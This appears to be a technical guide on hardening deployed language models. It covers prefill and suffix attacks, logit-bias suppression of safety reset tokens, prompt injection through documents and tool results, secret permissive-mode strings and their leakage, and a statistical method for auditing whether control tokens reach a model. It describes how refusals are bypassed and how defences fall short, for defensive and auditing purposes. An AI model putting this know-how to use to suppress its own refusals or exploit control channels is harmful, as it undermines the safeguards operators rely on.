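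Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, trained models to start over when a partial reply becomes unsafe. The model writes a special reset token followed by a safe reply, and the server discards everything up to and including the token. Ordinary fine-tuning on such examples had little effect, because Llama 3 8B then wrote the token in only 0.2% of its replies to the safety test. After further training that compared better and worse replies, it wrote the token in 49.9% of replies, and unsafe answers fell to 1.5%, versus 5.2% for a model given the same training without resets.

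The table shows how often attacks succeeded before and after each remedy. Only these before-and-after comparisons are meaningful, because the two studies used different models, requests and judges.

| Attack | Llama 2 7B Chat, before | With recovery training | Llama 3 8B, no resets | With resets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful or affirmative opening supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% | 85.0% | 2.6% |
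| Suffix optimised with gradients | 65.6% | 19.0% | 62.5% | 16.5% |
| Varied sampling settings, or ten attempts | 54.9% | 11.3% | 66% | 16% |
| Jailbreak prompts rewritten by software | not tested | not tested | 84.0% | 37.0% |
| Attack designed to prevent resets | not tested | not tested | 73.0% | 21.0% |

The reset token makes replies safer, so suppressing it can also do harm. Zhang, Chi and colleagues assumed that callers couldn't write the token or bias its score. When they applied a bias of −20, which divides the token's odds by about 485 million, the share of unsafe replies doubled, but only to about 3%, because the test used plain requests. When the opening of the reply was supplied, 98.9% of replies contained a reset, so suppressing the token there would probably do much more harm. Anyone running the weights can suppress it, or read the text that a server would have discarded.

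Later methods give models more tokens of this kind. *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) lets a model return to any earlier point in the reply and replace only the unsafe part. In *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026), the model writes one token for the type of violation and another for how far to go back. Both methods let the operator make backtracking more or less likely for each kind of violation. A host should keep those settings away from callers, as it should a refusal threshold.

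Results from 2025 suggest that recovery training mostly moves the weak point further into the reply. Qi and colleagues supplied at most 40 tokens of a harmful answer, within the 100 they had trained on. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues trained Gemma 2 9B with the same approach and supplied 500 tokens. The trained model refused only 47% to 61% of the time, compared with 1.3% or less for the original. Claude Sonnet 4 refused fewer than a quarter of requests after 100 supplied tokens. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) reports that supplied openings still worked on Qwen3-8B 44.5% of the time with the paper's own training method, and 69.3% to 73.4% with the existing methods it tested.

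Zhang, Estornell and colleagues propose a defense using the structural tokens that normally open the assistant's turn. At regular intervals, such as every 100 tokens, the server copies the conversation, inserts these tokens, and lets the model write up to 20 more. If the new text contains a refusal, the server returns it and stops. Otherwise it discards the copy and continues the original reply. With this defense, Claude Sonnet 4 refused more than 95% of the time, even after 500 tokens of a harmful answer.

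A second version replaces the extra writing with a simple classifier that reads the model's internal state at the inserted markers, where harmful and harmless conversations are easy to tell apart. On the open models tested, this kept refusals near 100% for harmful openings of up to 2,500 tokens, with few refusals of harmless requests. It also kept working after further fine-tuning, whether or not the fine-tuning was harmful, which would help a host that lets customers train models. But the server has to insert the markers, so the method doesn't restrain people who run the model themselves.

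*ShallowDefend* (2026) keeps the decision near the start of the reply but makes it explicit. The model writes an assessment and then a decision, which determines the answer. The paper says this removes the single point of attack that shallow alignment creates, but its measurements show that the safety-trained model differs from the untrained one mainly during the assessment and around the decision, and that the two converge afterwards. A caller who could prefill the reply past the decision would presumably meet little resistance, so a host using this design should still reject prefills.

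None of these methods helps much when the reply is a single letter, because the model has no later token in which to recover. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* traced the loss of refusals in multiple-choice questions to the instruction to answer with only a letter. On questions that Llama 3.1 8B usually refused in open form, that instruction cut the probability that the reply would open with a refusal from about 50% to 5%. The effect was the same whether the instruction was in the system prompt or the user's message. Disabling ten of the internal components that promote the answer letters raised the probability of refusal only from under 1% to about 5%, and the same test on Qwen3-8B didn't restore refusals. For replies this short, the safety check has to happen before the model answers or outside the model.

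Hosts that offer fine-tuning can also limit how much it changes the first few tokens of an answer. In a test by Qi and colleagues, six training steps on harmful examples raised Llama 2 7B Chat's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the largest changes were in the first few tokens. They designed a training loss that keeps the probabilities of the first five tokens close to the original model's. After full training on 100 harmful examples, the rate was 4.6% with this loss and 88.9% without it.

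When customers tried to install their own secret trigger, the same loss reduced harmful answers to triggered requests from 90.9% to 10.9%. After fine-tuning, accuracy on school mathematics was 37.4% with this loss instead of 41.7%, while scores on two other tasks hardly changed. But the host chooses the loss, and someone fine-tuning downloaded weights would use the ordinary one.

### Marking the origin of text inside the network

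All the choices so far accept that the input doesn't record who wrote a token. *Instructional Segment Embedding* (2024), usually shortened to ISE, adds a term for the source to each token's usual vector, E(tᵢ). Leaving position aside, the vector becomes

vᵢ = E(tᵢ) + S(hᵢ)

where hᵢ is a number from 0 to 3 for the source of the text, such as the system or the user, and S(hᵢ) is a vector that the model learns for that source during fine-tuning. The server sets hᵢ, so a caller can't change it by typing.

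Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, use a rotation instead of an added vector. They leave instructions as they are, but split the vector of each data token into pairs of numbers and turn each pair by 90 degrees:

(a, b) → (−b, a)

The new vector has the same length as the old one and is at right angles to it, since a × (−b) + b × a = 0. A word therefore has one vector in an instruction and a clearly different one in data. The rotation adds nothing for the model to learn.

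They fine-tuned six base models on about 52,000 ordinary examples, with no training against attacks. For comparison, they also trained the same models with ISE, and separately with reserved delimiters and a prompt that identified the data. The table shows how often instructions hidden in the data succeeded, averaged over the six models.

| Test | Delimiters and prompt | ASIDE |
| --- | --- | --- |
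| BIPIA, text tasks | 14.7% | 4.9% |
| BIPIA, code tasks | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| StruQ's attacks, familiar tasks | 45.6% | 28.1% |
| StruQ's attacks, unfamiliar tasks | 45% | 36% |

ISE was no more than two points better than the delimiters on any of these tests, possibly because its signal fades in later layers. A simple classifier could perfectly separate instructions from data in the first layer of the ISE model, but in later layers it did only about as well as with the ordinary model. With ASIDE the separation remained much clearer. Giving the injected text instruction vectors instead of data vectors nearly doubled the attack's success, so the rotation itself provided some of the protection.

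ASIDE is far from a complete defence. On Llama 2 7B, it made StruQ's attacks on unfamiliar tasks slightly more successful. When the attacker was the user, ASIDE reduced attack success by about nine points on two benchmarks, by under three on another and not at all on a fourth. Zverev and colleagues tested only single-turn conversations with two kinds of text, instructions and data, and their method requires the deployer to know in advance which text is which. The deployer of an email program knows this, but a general chatbot receives both in the same message. Yang and colleagues also measured a loss of accuracy with ASIDE that Zverev and colleagues mostly didn't find.

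*Context-Aware Hierarchical Learning* (2025) adds another learned component to ISE for each source, meant to adjust the signal for individual tokens. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* argues that a model infers who is speaking partly from features an attacker controls, which suggests why such methods may keep falling short. Even if the server sets the mark correctly, the model may give more weight to the style of the text.

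A developer could apply the same idea to a mode token by training the model to obey it only when it carries the system's mark. The token's ID in a user message would then produce a different vector from the one the model learned to obey. This could protect the token even on an interface that accepts IDs, provided the server sets the marks and doesn't label a caller's prefill as the model's own text. Neither ISE nor ASIDE has been tested for this use. Anyone running the weights can also set any mark they like.

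### Options for three settings

In the table, a hosted open-weight model is one that a company runs for its customers although anyone can download the same weights.

| Option | Closed API | Hosted open-weight model | Downloaded weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate checkpoint or adapter, chosen by account | Strong | Strong if the host keeps the permissive part private | Works only if the developer never publishes the permissive part |
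| External classifier | Useful, adjustable by account | Useful, adjustable by account | User can leave it out |
| Permissive token inserted by the server | Depends on closing every other route | Same, and public files may reveal the token | Available to anyone who finds it |
| Cautious token on a model that is safe without it | Useful if callers can't suppress it | Useful if callers can't suppress it | Optional, but adds little danger |
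| Training on misplaced tokens | Untested backup for mistakes by the host | Untested backup for mistakes by the host | May protect users from hostile documents |
| Renaming after a leak | Quick for a dedicated token | Quick on the host's copy | Doesn't reach existing copies |
| Refusals trained beyond the opening | Helps if a prefill gets through | Helps if a prefill gets through | Helps until someone retrains the model |
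| Origin marks | Partial protection | Partial protection, after retraining | User sets the marks |

### A permissive mode for vetted researchers

A developer might serve a model to the public but want to give 200 vetted biosecurity researchers answers that the public version refuses. It might also plan to publish the public version's weights later.

The cheapest design is to train a permissive mode and give every researcher the same secret string. Suppose each researcher has a 1% chance of leaking it in a given year. The chance of at least one leak is then

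1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

and one leak exposes the mode to everyone. With individual accounts and the same 1% chance, the developer should expect about two leaked credentials a year. Each would expose a single account, which the developer can suspend.

Individual accounts are therefore clearly better. It is better to train the permissive behaviour as an adapter, keep it on the server and load it only for approved accounts. If the server inserted a mode token instead, the permissive behaviour would be in the weights that the developer plans to publish. A request from any other account, or one whose account check fails, goes to the public model. An external classifier can stay on for all accounts, with a looser setting for the researchers and a short list of requests that it blocks for everyone.

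If the serving software can't load adapters by account, a dedicated token is an acceptable second choice for the hosted service. The server should insert the token in a system prompt that researchers can't edit, and should reject it everywhere else. The developer should also train the model to ignore the token in other positions. For the later release, the developer should publish a checkpoint from before the permissive training, since deleting the token after that training would leave the behaviour in the weights.

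A private adapter keeps only the permissive training out of the release. To keep hazardous facts out of the public model, the developer would also need to filter the training data or confine those facts to a removable module.

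## Testing a deployment for exposed control tokens

A host can plan its defences well and still send tool results through the wrong tokenizer or overlook an API field. An auditor can find such mistakes by trying every control token through every channel. The host should first give written permission that names the model, the platform, the accounts and the harmful subjects the tests may touch. The auditor also needs to see the final token IDs, because many faults are hard to detect from outside the system.

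Suppose a company runs a customer assistant on an open-weight model. The company has fine-tuned the model to use refusal and respond tokens, and to switch into a permissive mode when a secret string appears in the system prompt. The permissive mode is meant for the company's red team. The assistant reads uploaded documents and calls tools.

### The inventory

The auditor starts by listing every special token and secret string. Most of them are in the tokenizer files and the chat template, and counting the IDs that the weights accept will reveal any unnamed tokens. The auditor has to ask the people who trained the model about secret strings made of ordinary text.

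| Entry | Purpose | Who should write it | Expected effect on refusals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Turn-start marker | Opens a message | Template, and the model within its own turn | Indirect, through the role that follows it |
| Refusal token | Starts a refusal | Model, or the host's threshold software | More refusals |
| Respond token | Starts an answer | Model, or the host's threshold software | Fewer refusals |
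| Red-team string | Selects the permissive mode | Server, for red-team accounts only | Far fewer refusals |
| Spare reserved ID | None | Nobody | Probably none |

The last column holds predictions until the auditor runs the tests and replaces them with measurements. The finished inventory would be very useful to an attacker, so the auditor should list each secret string only by a label and keep the string itself in the company's password store.

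### The test grid

Pairing each of the five inventory entries with each of the six channels gives a grid of 30 cells. The table shows 18 of them, with invented results.

| Channel | Turn-start marker | Respond token | Red-team string |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Message text | Becomes ordinary text | Becomes ordinary text | Arrives intact |
| Role field | Arrives by design | Caller can't place it | Arrives in the system prompt |
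| Prefill | Server rejects the request | Server rejects the request | Server rejects the request |
| Uploaded document | Becomes ordinary text | Becomes ordinary text | Arrives intact |
| Tool result | Arrives as a reserved ID | Arrives as a reserved ID | Arrives intact |
| Sampling settings | Caller can change its score | Caller can change its score | Caller can't place it |

The two reserved IDs in the tool-result row probably both appear because the company left tool results on the default tokenizer, although it encodes messages and documents separately from the template.

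The red-team string is ordinary text, so a caller can send it through any field where the server accepts text. Only a test of the model's behaviour can show whether that is a problem. The role field is the most urgent to test because it lets a caller put the string where the model learned to obey it.

Some attacks need two channels at once, for example a red-team string in a message and a bias on the refusal token. Testing every pair of channels would take too long for most audits, but the auditor can add tests for the pairs that a caller could easily use together.

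### Does the token arrive?

For each cell, the auditor sends a harmless request containing the token and has the engine record the list of token IDs the model receives. The auditor then checks whether the caller's part of the list contains a reserved ID.

The auditor should also check that the test can detect a failure. If the auditor inserts the reserved ID directly on a test copy of the server, the ID should appear in the record. If it doesn't, the logging happens too early, perhaps before a later component encodes the text again.

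An encoder normally treats the same text the same way every time, so one request settles a cell for that exact text. Altered spellings need their own requests.

Sampling settings leave the input unchanged, so the auditor compares the first token's probabilities with and without the setting. The entry *CWE-1434* in MITRE's Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of software weaknesses, recommends a similar method for finding unsafe settings. The tester varies the settings, compares the results, and checks whether the distribution of tokens looks as expected. MITRE rates this method as moderately effective. The entry gives temperature and two settings that limit the model to its most likely tokens as examples, but it doesn't mention logit bias.

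An auditor without access to the token IDs can still use token counts and the model's replies. If those leave a cell unclear, the right entry is "unknown", because a harmless-looking reply is weak evidence that the token didn't arrive.

### Does it change refusals?

If a control token reaches the model, or the caller can change its score, the auditor measures how refusals change. This requires a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones that resemble them. The harmful requests can come from an established benchmark. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, lists several, including HarmBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT. Some of the harmless requests could come from XSTest's harmless prompts.

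The tester sends every request under three conditions: without the token, with it, and with a meaningless string of similar length in the same place. The meaningless string is included because strange text alone can change whether a model refuses, as Si and colleagues' random strings seem to have done. Everything else stays fixed, including the system prompt and the sampling settings.

The harmful set shows lost refusals, and the harmless set shows excess ones, which a token planted in a shared document could cause.

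Much of the remaining method is ordinary good practice. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) collects it in a guide from an international network of government AI institutes, whose ten members include the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. Several of its recommendations apply here:

- Check that the model behaves normally before testing it. Heavy compression, engine bugs and mistakes in the chat template can all change a model's behaviour, and an auditor could mistake any of these for the effect of a token. Comparing a few results with the developer's published scores should reveal a large problem.
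- Run each request several times. Replies can vary even at a temperature of zero, for example because of how the provider groups requests.
- Have people grade a sample of the replies and compare their grades with the automatic ones. The grader should see the whole reply, since some replies open with a refusal and then turn harmful.
- Use separate requests for exploring and for the final figures. An auditor who tries ten positions for a token and reports the worst on the same requests will tend to overstate its effect.
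- Record whether other safeguards were on. An external classifier may block a harmful reply and hide the fact that the model has stopped refusing, so it is worth testing both with and without it.

NAAIMES also warns that a model may score better on a benchmark that was in its training data. A model might refuse a well-known harmful request because it was trained on that request, so the auditor should add some unpublished ones.

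### No failures in 300 trials

Suppose the auditor types the respond token into 300 different harmful requests and the model refuses all of them. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If it is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.99%

The upper bound on the failure rate is approximately 3/n, so the result is consistent with any failure rate up to about 1%. To lower the bound to 0.1%, the auditor would need about 3,000 trials without a failure.

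A bound of 1% may be less reassuring than it sounds. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, a caller who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

The calculation also requires independent trials. Thirty requests repeated ten times each aren't 300 independent trials, because a model that refuses a request once will probably refuse it again. In the extreme case where the ten repeats of each request always agree, the auditor has only 30 independent trials, and the bound rises to 9.5%.

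### A drop from 480 refusals to 455

The second calculation compares refusals with and without the token. The auditor sends 500 harmful requests without the token and gets 480 refusals. The same requests with the token get 455 refusals. Because every request ran both ways, the auditor can count the requests whose outcome changed.

| | Refused with the token | Not refused with the token |
| --- | --- | --- |
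| Refused without the token | 450 | 30 |
| Not refused without the token | 5 | 15 |

The 465 requests that came out the same way twice say nothing about the direction of the effect. McNemar's test uses only the other 35. If the token had no effect, each of these would be as likely to go one way as the other, like 35 coin tosses, and 30 against 5 would be a very uneven result. With b refusals lost and c gained, and with a correction of 1 because the counts are whole numbers, the test statistic is

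(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = (|30 − 5| − 1)² / (30 + 5) = 576 / 35 ≈ 16.5

A value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level, and chance alone would produce a value of 16.5 or more only about once in 20,000 tests. The refusal rate fell by 5 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 2.7 to 7.3.

The totals alone wouldn't have been enough, because 45 refusals lost and 20 gained would also give totals of 480 and 455, but a statistic of only 8.9. The difference matters in a large grid, where an auditor who tests 30 harmless cells at the 5% level should expect one or two false alarms. Dividing the 5% by 30 raises the threshold to about 9.9, which the first result easily exceeds and the second doesn't.

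Repeated runs complicate the analysis because McNemar's test expects one outcome per request in each condition. The auditor could take the majority result for each request or use a generalised linear mixed model, which can account for differences between requests. NIST tried this kind of model on benchmark results from 22 language models and found that it often measures uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

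### What an attacker does differently

Both calculations treat the requests as a fair sample of what the service will face. But an adaptive attacker changes the wording, the token's position or the channel after each refusal, and needs only one combination that works. The 1% bound doesn't apply to requests chosen this way, and McNemar's test shows only how the token affected these 500 requests.

On most of the models that Zhan and colleagues tested, searching for substitutes for encoded markers worked far better than using six fixed substitutes, so an audit that tried only those six would have badly understated the risk.

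NIST similarly cautions that evaluations can miss weaknesses that people with more time, resources or luck could exploit, and recommends that people who propose a defence also try to break it. An audit should therefore reserve some time for a tester who knows the results so far and is free to adapt. This testing doesn't produce a simple error bar, so the report can instead state how many people searched, for how long, through which channels, and what they found.

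### When to test again

| Change | What could go wrong | Tests to repeat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tokenizer | A marker gets a new ID or a different default | Arrival, every text channel |
| Chat template | Tokens or messages end up in new positions | Arrival and behaviour |
| Inference engine | The engine encodes text again or applies settings in a new order | Arrival and sampling settings |
| New API field | Callers gain a channel that the grid doesn't have | Every token through the new channel |
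| New host | Any part of the serving stack may differ | The whole grid |
| New weights or fine-tuning | The model may respond to a token differently | Behaviour |

The full behaviour tests are resource-intensive, but the arrival tests take seconds and need no harmful requests. A host can run them automatically before every release, and once a day in case a supplier makes an unannounced change. Recording a cryptographic hash of the tokenizer and template files lets the host detect even small edits to them.

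### Logs and leaked tokens

The host should log the final token IDs as well as the text, and record which part of the request each stretch of IDs came from, so it can raise an alarm when a reserved ID comes from message content. The log should also include the sampling settings and the versions of the model, template and engine. These records contain customers' words and possibly the secret strings, so only a few people should have access.

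Secret strings may leak through the model itself. MITRE's *CWE-1427*, the CWE entry on prompt injection, describes a joke-telling assistant that reveals a secret in its system prompt when a user asks for it. MITRE suggests instructing the model never to reveal the secret, but adds that it would be safer to keep secrets out of the prompt. CIRCL, a Luxembourg computer security centre, lists a November 2026 vulnerability in which logged-in users of OpsTree REMS could get its chat assistant to disclose the hidden system prompt.

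If the red-team string appears on a public forum, the company's first step is to block access to the permissive mode. The surest way is to move public traffic to a checkpoint that never had that mode. If there isn't one, the server can reject the string in every field a caller controls, but this is a stopgap because a near copy of the string might also trigger the mode.

The company should then preserve its logs and search them back to the earliest date when the string could have leaked. It can search for a dedicated token by its ID, but it should search for a string of ordinary text in the decoded text, because the tokenizer may split the string differently depending on the surrounding characters. From the results, the company can see which accounts used the mode, what they received, and whom it needs to contact.

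Replacing the token makes sense only after that. A dedicated token is easy to replace, but replacing a string of ordinary text requires retraining. The company also has to find out how the string leaked, or the new one may leak the same way. After the replacement, the auditor repeats the behaviour tests with the old string, which should now have no more effect than a random one. If the weights are already public, the developer can only warn users and offer a corrected version.

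### Reporting a fault to others

A fault may lie in the engine or the model rather than the deployment. If a current engine turns typed markers into reserved IDs despite the correct settings, its maintainers need to know before the public does. If a token suppresses refusals more than the documentation suggests, the model's developer should be told.

The eventual public notice can be useful without containing a working attack. In an October 2026 record published by GCVE, GitLab disclosed that a logged-in user could insert crafted content into an AI agent's instructions, possibly causing commands to run under other users' names. The record gives the cause as improper neutralisation of "special elements" in the conversation, but doesn't specify whether those were control tokens. It also lists the affected and fixed versions, so an administrator can tell who could exploit the fault, what could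 happen and which version to install.

### How far official guidance goes

Official guidance covers prompt injection and general testing much better than it covers special tokens. MITRE's *CWE-1427* comes closest. It advises developers to keep "LLM-specific syntax", such as markup tags, out of prompts, to run the same test several times, and to test again whenever the model or its weights change, but it doesn't explain how to check token IDs.

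NIST says that limiting callers' control over temperature and logit bias, and their access to token probabilities, can make some attacks less effective, though it also hinders some legitimate uses. It also describes how hidden instructions could make a model write an end-of-text marker and return an empty reply. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft guide on choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results.

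The UK AI Security Institute contributed to the science behind the network's guide, which cites the institute's work on drawing out a model's abilities and analysing logs. But the guide explicitly excludes safeguard tests, including refusal testing, so an auditor has to adapt its advice.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance for software developers, recommends filtering a model's inputs and outputs and giving the model as little access to other systems as possible, according to SC Media. A filter for risky words might not detect a turn marker, but limited access would reduce the damage from a forged tool call.

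MITRE's *CWE VIEW* of AI products, published in April 2026, lists 17 weaknesses, none of them specific to special tokens. One of the older, general entries, CWE-116, describes the problem well. It covers software that prepares a structured message but encodes the data in it wrongly, so that the message loses its intended structure. An auditor who finds that a marker typed as text reaches the model as a reserved token ID could cite CWE-116 alongside *CWE-1427* to show the engineers that the fault is in their encoding and that they can fix it without retraining the model.
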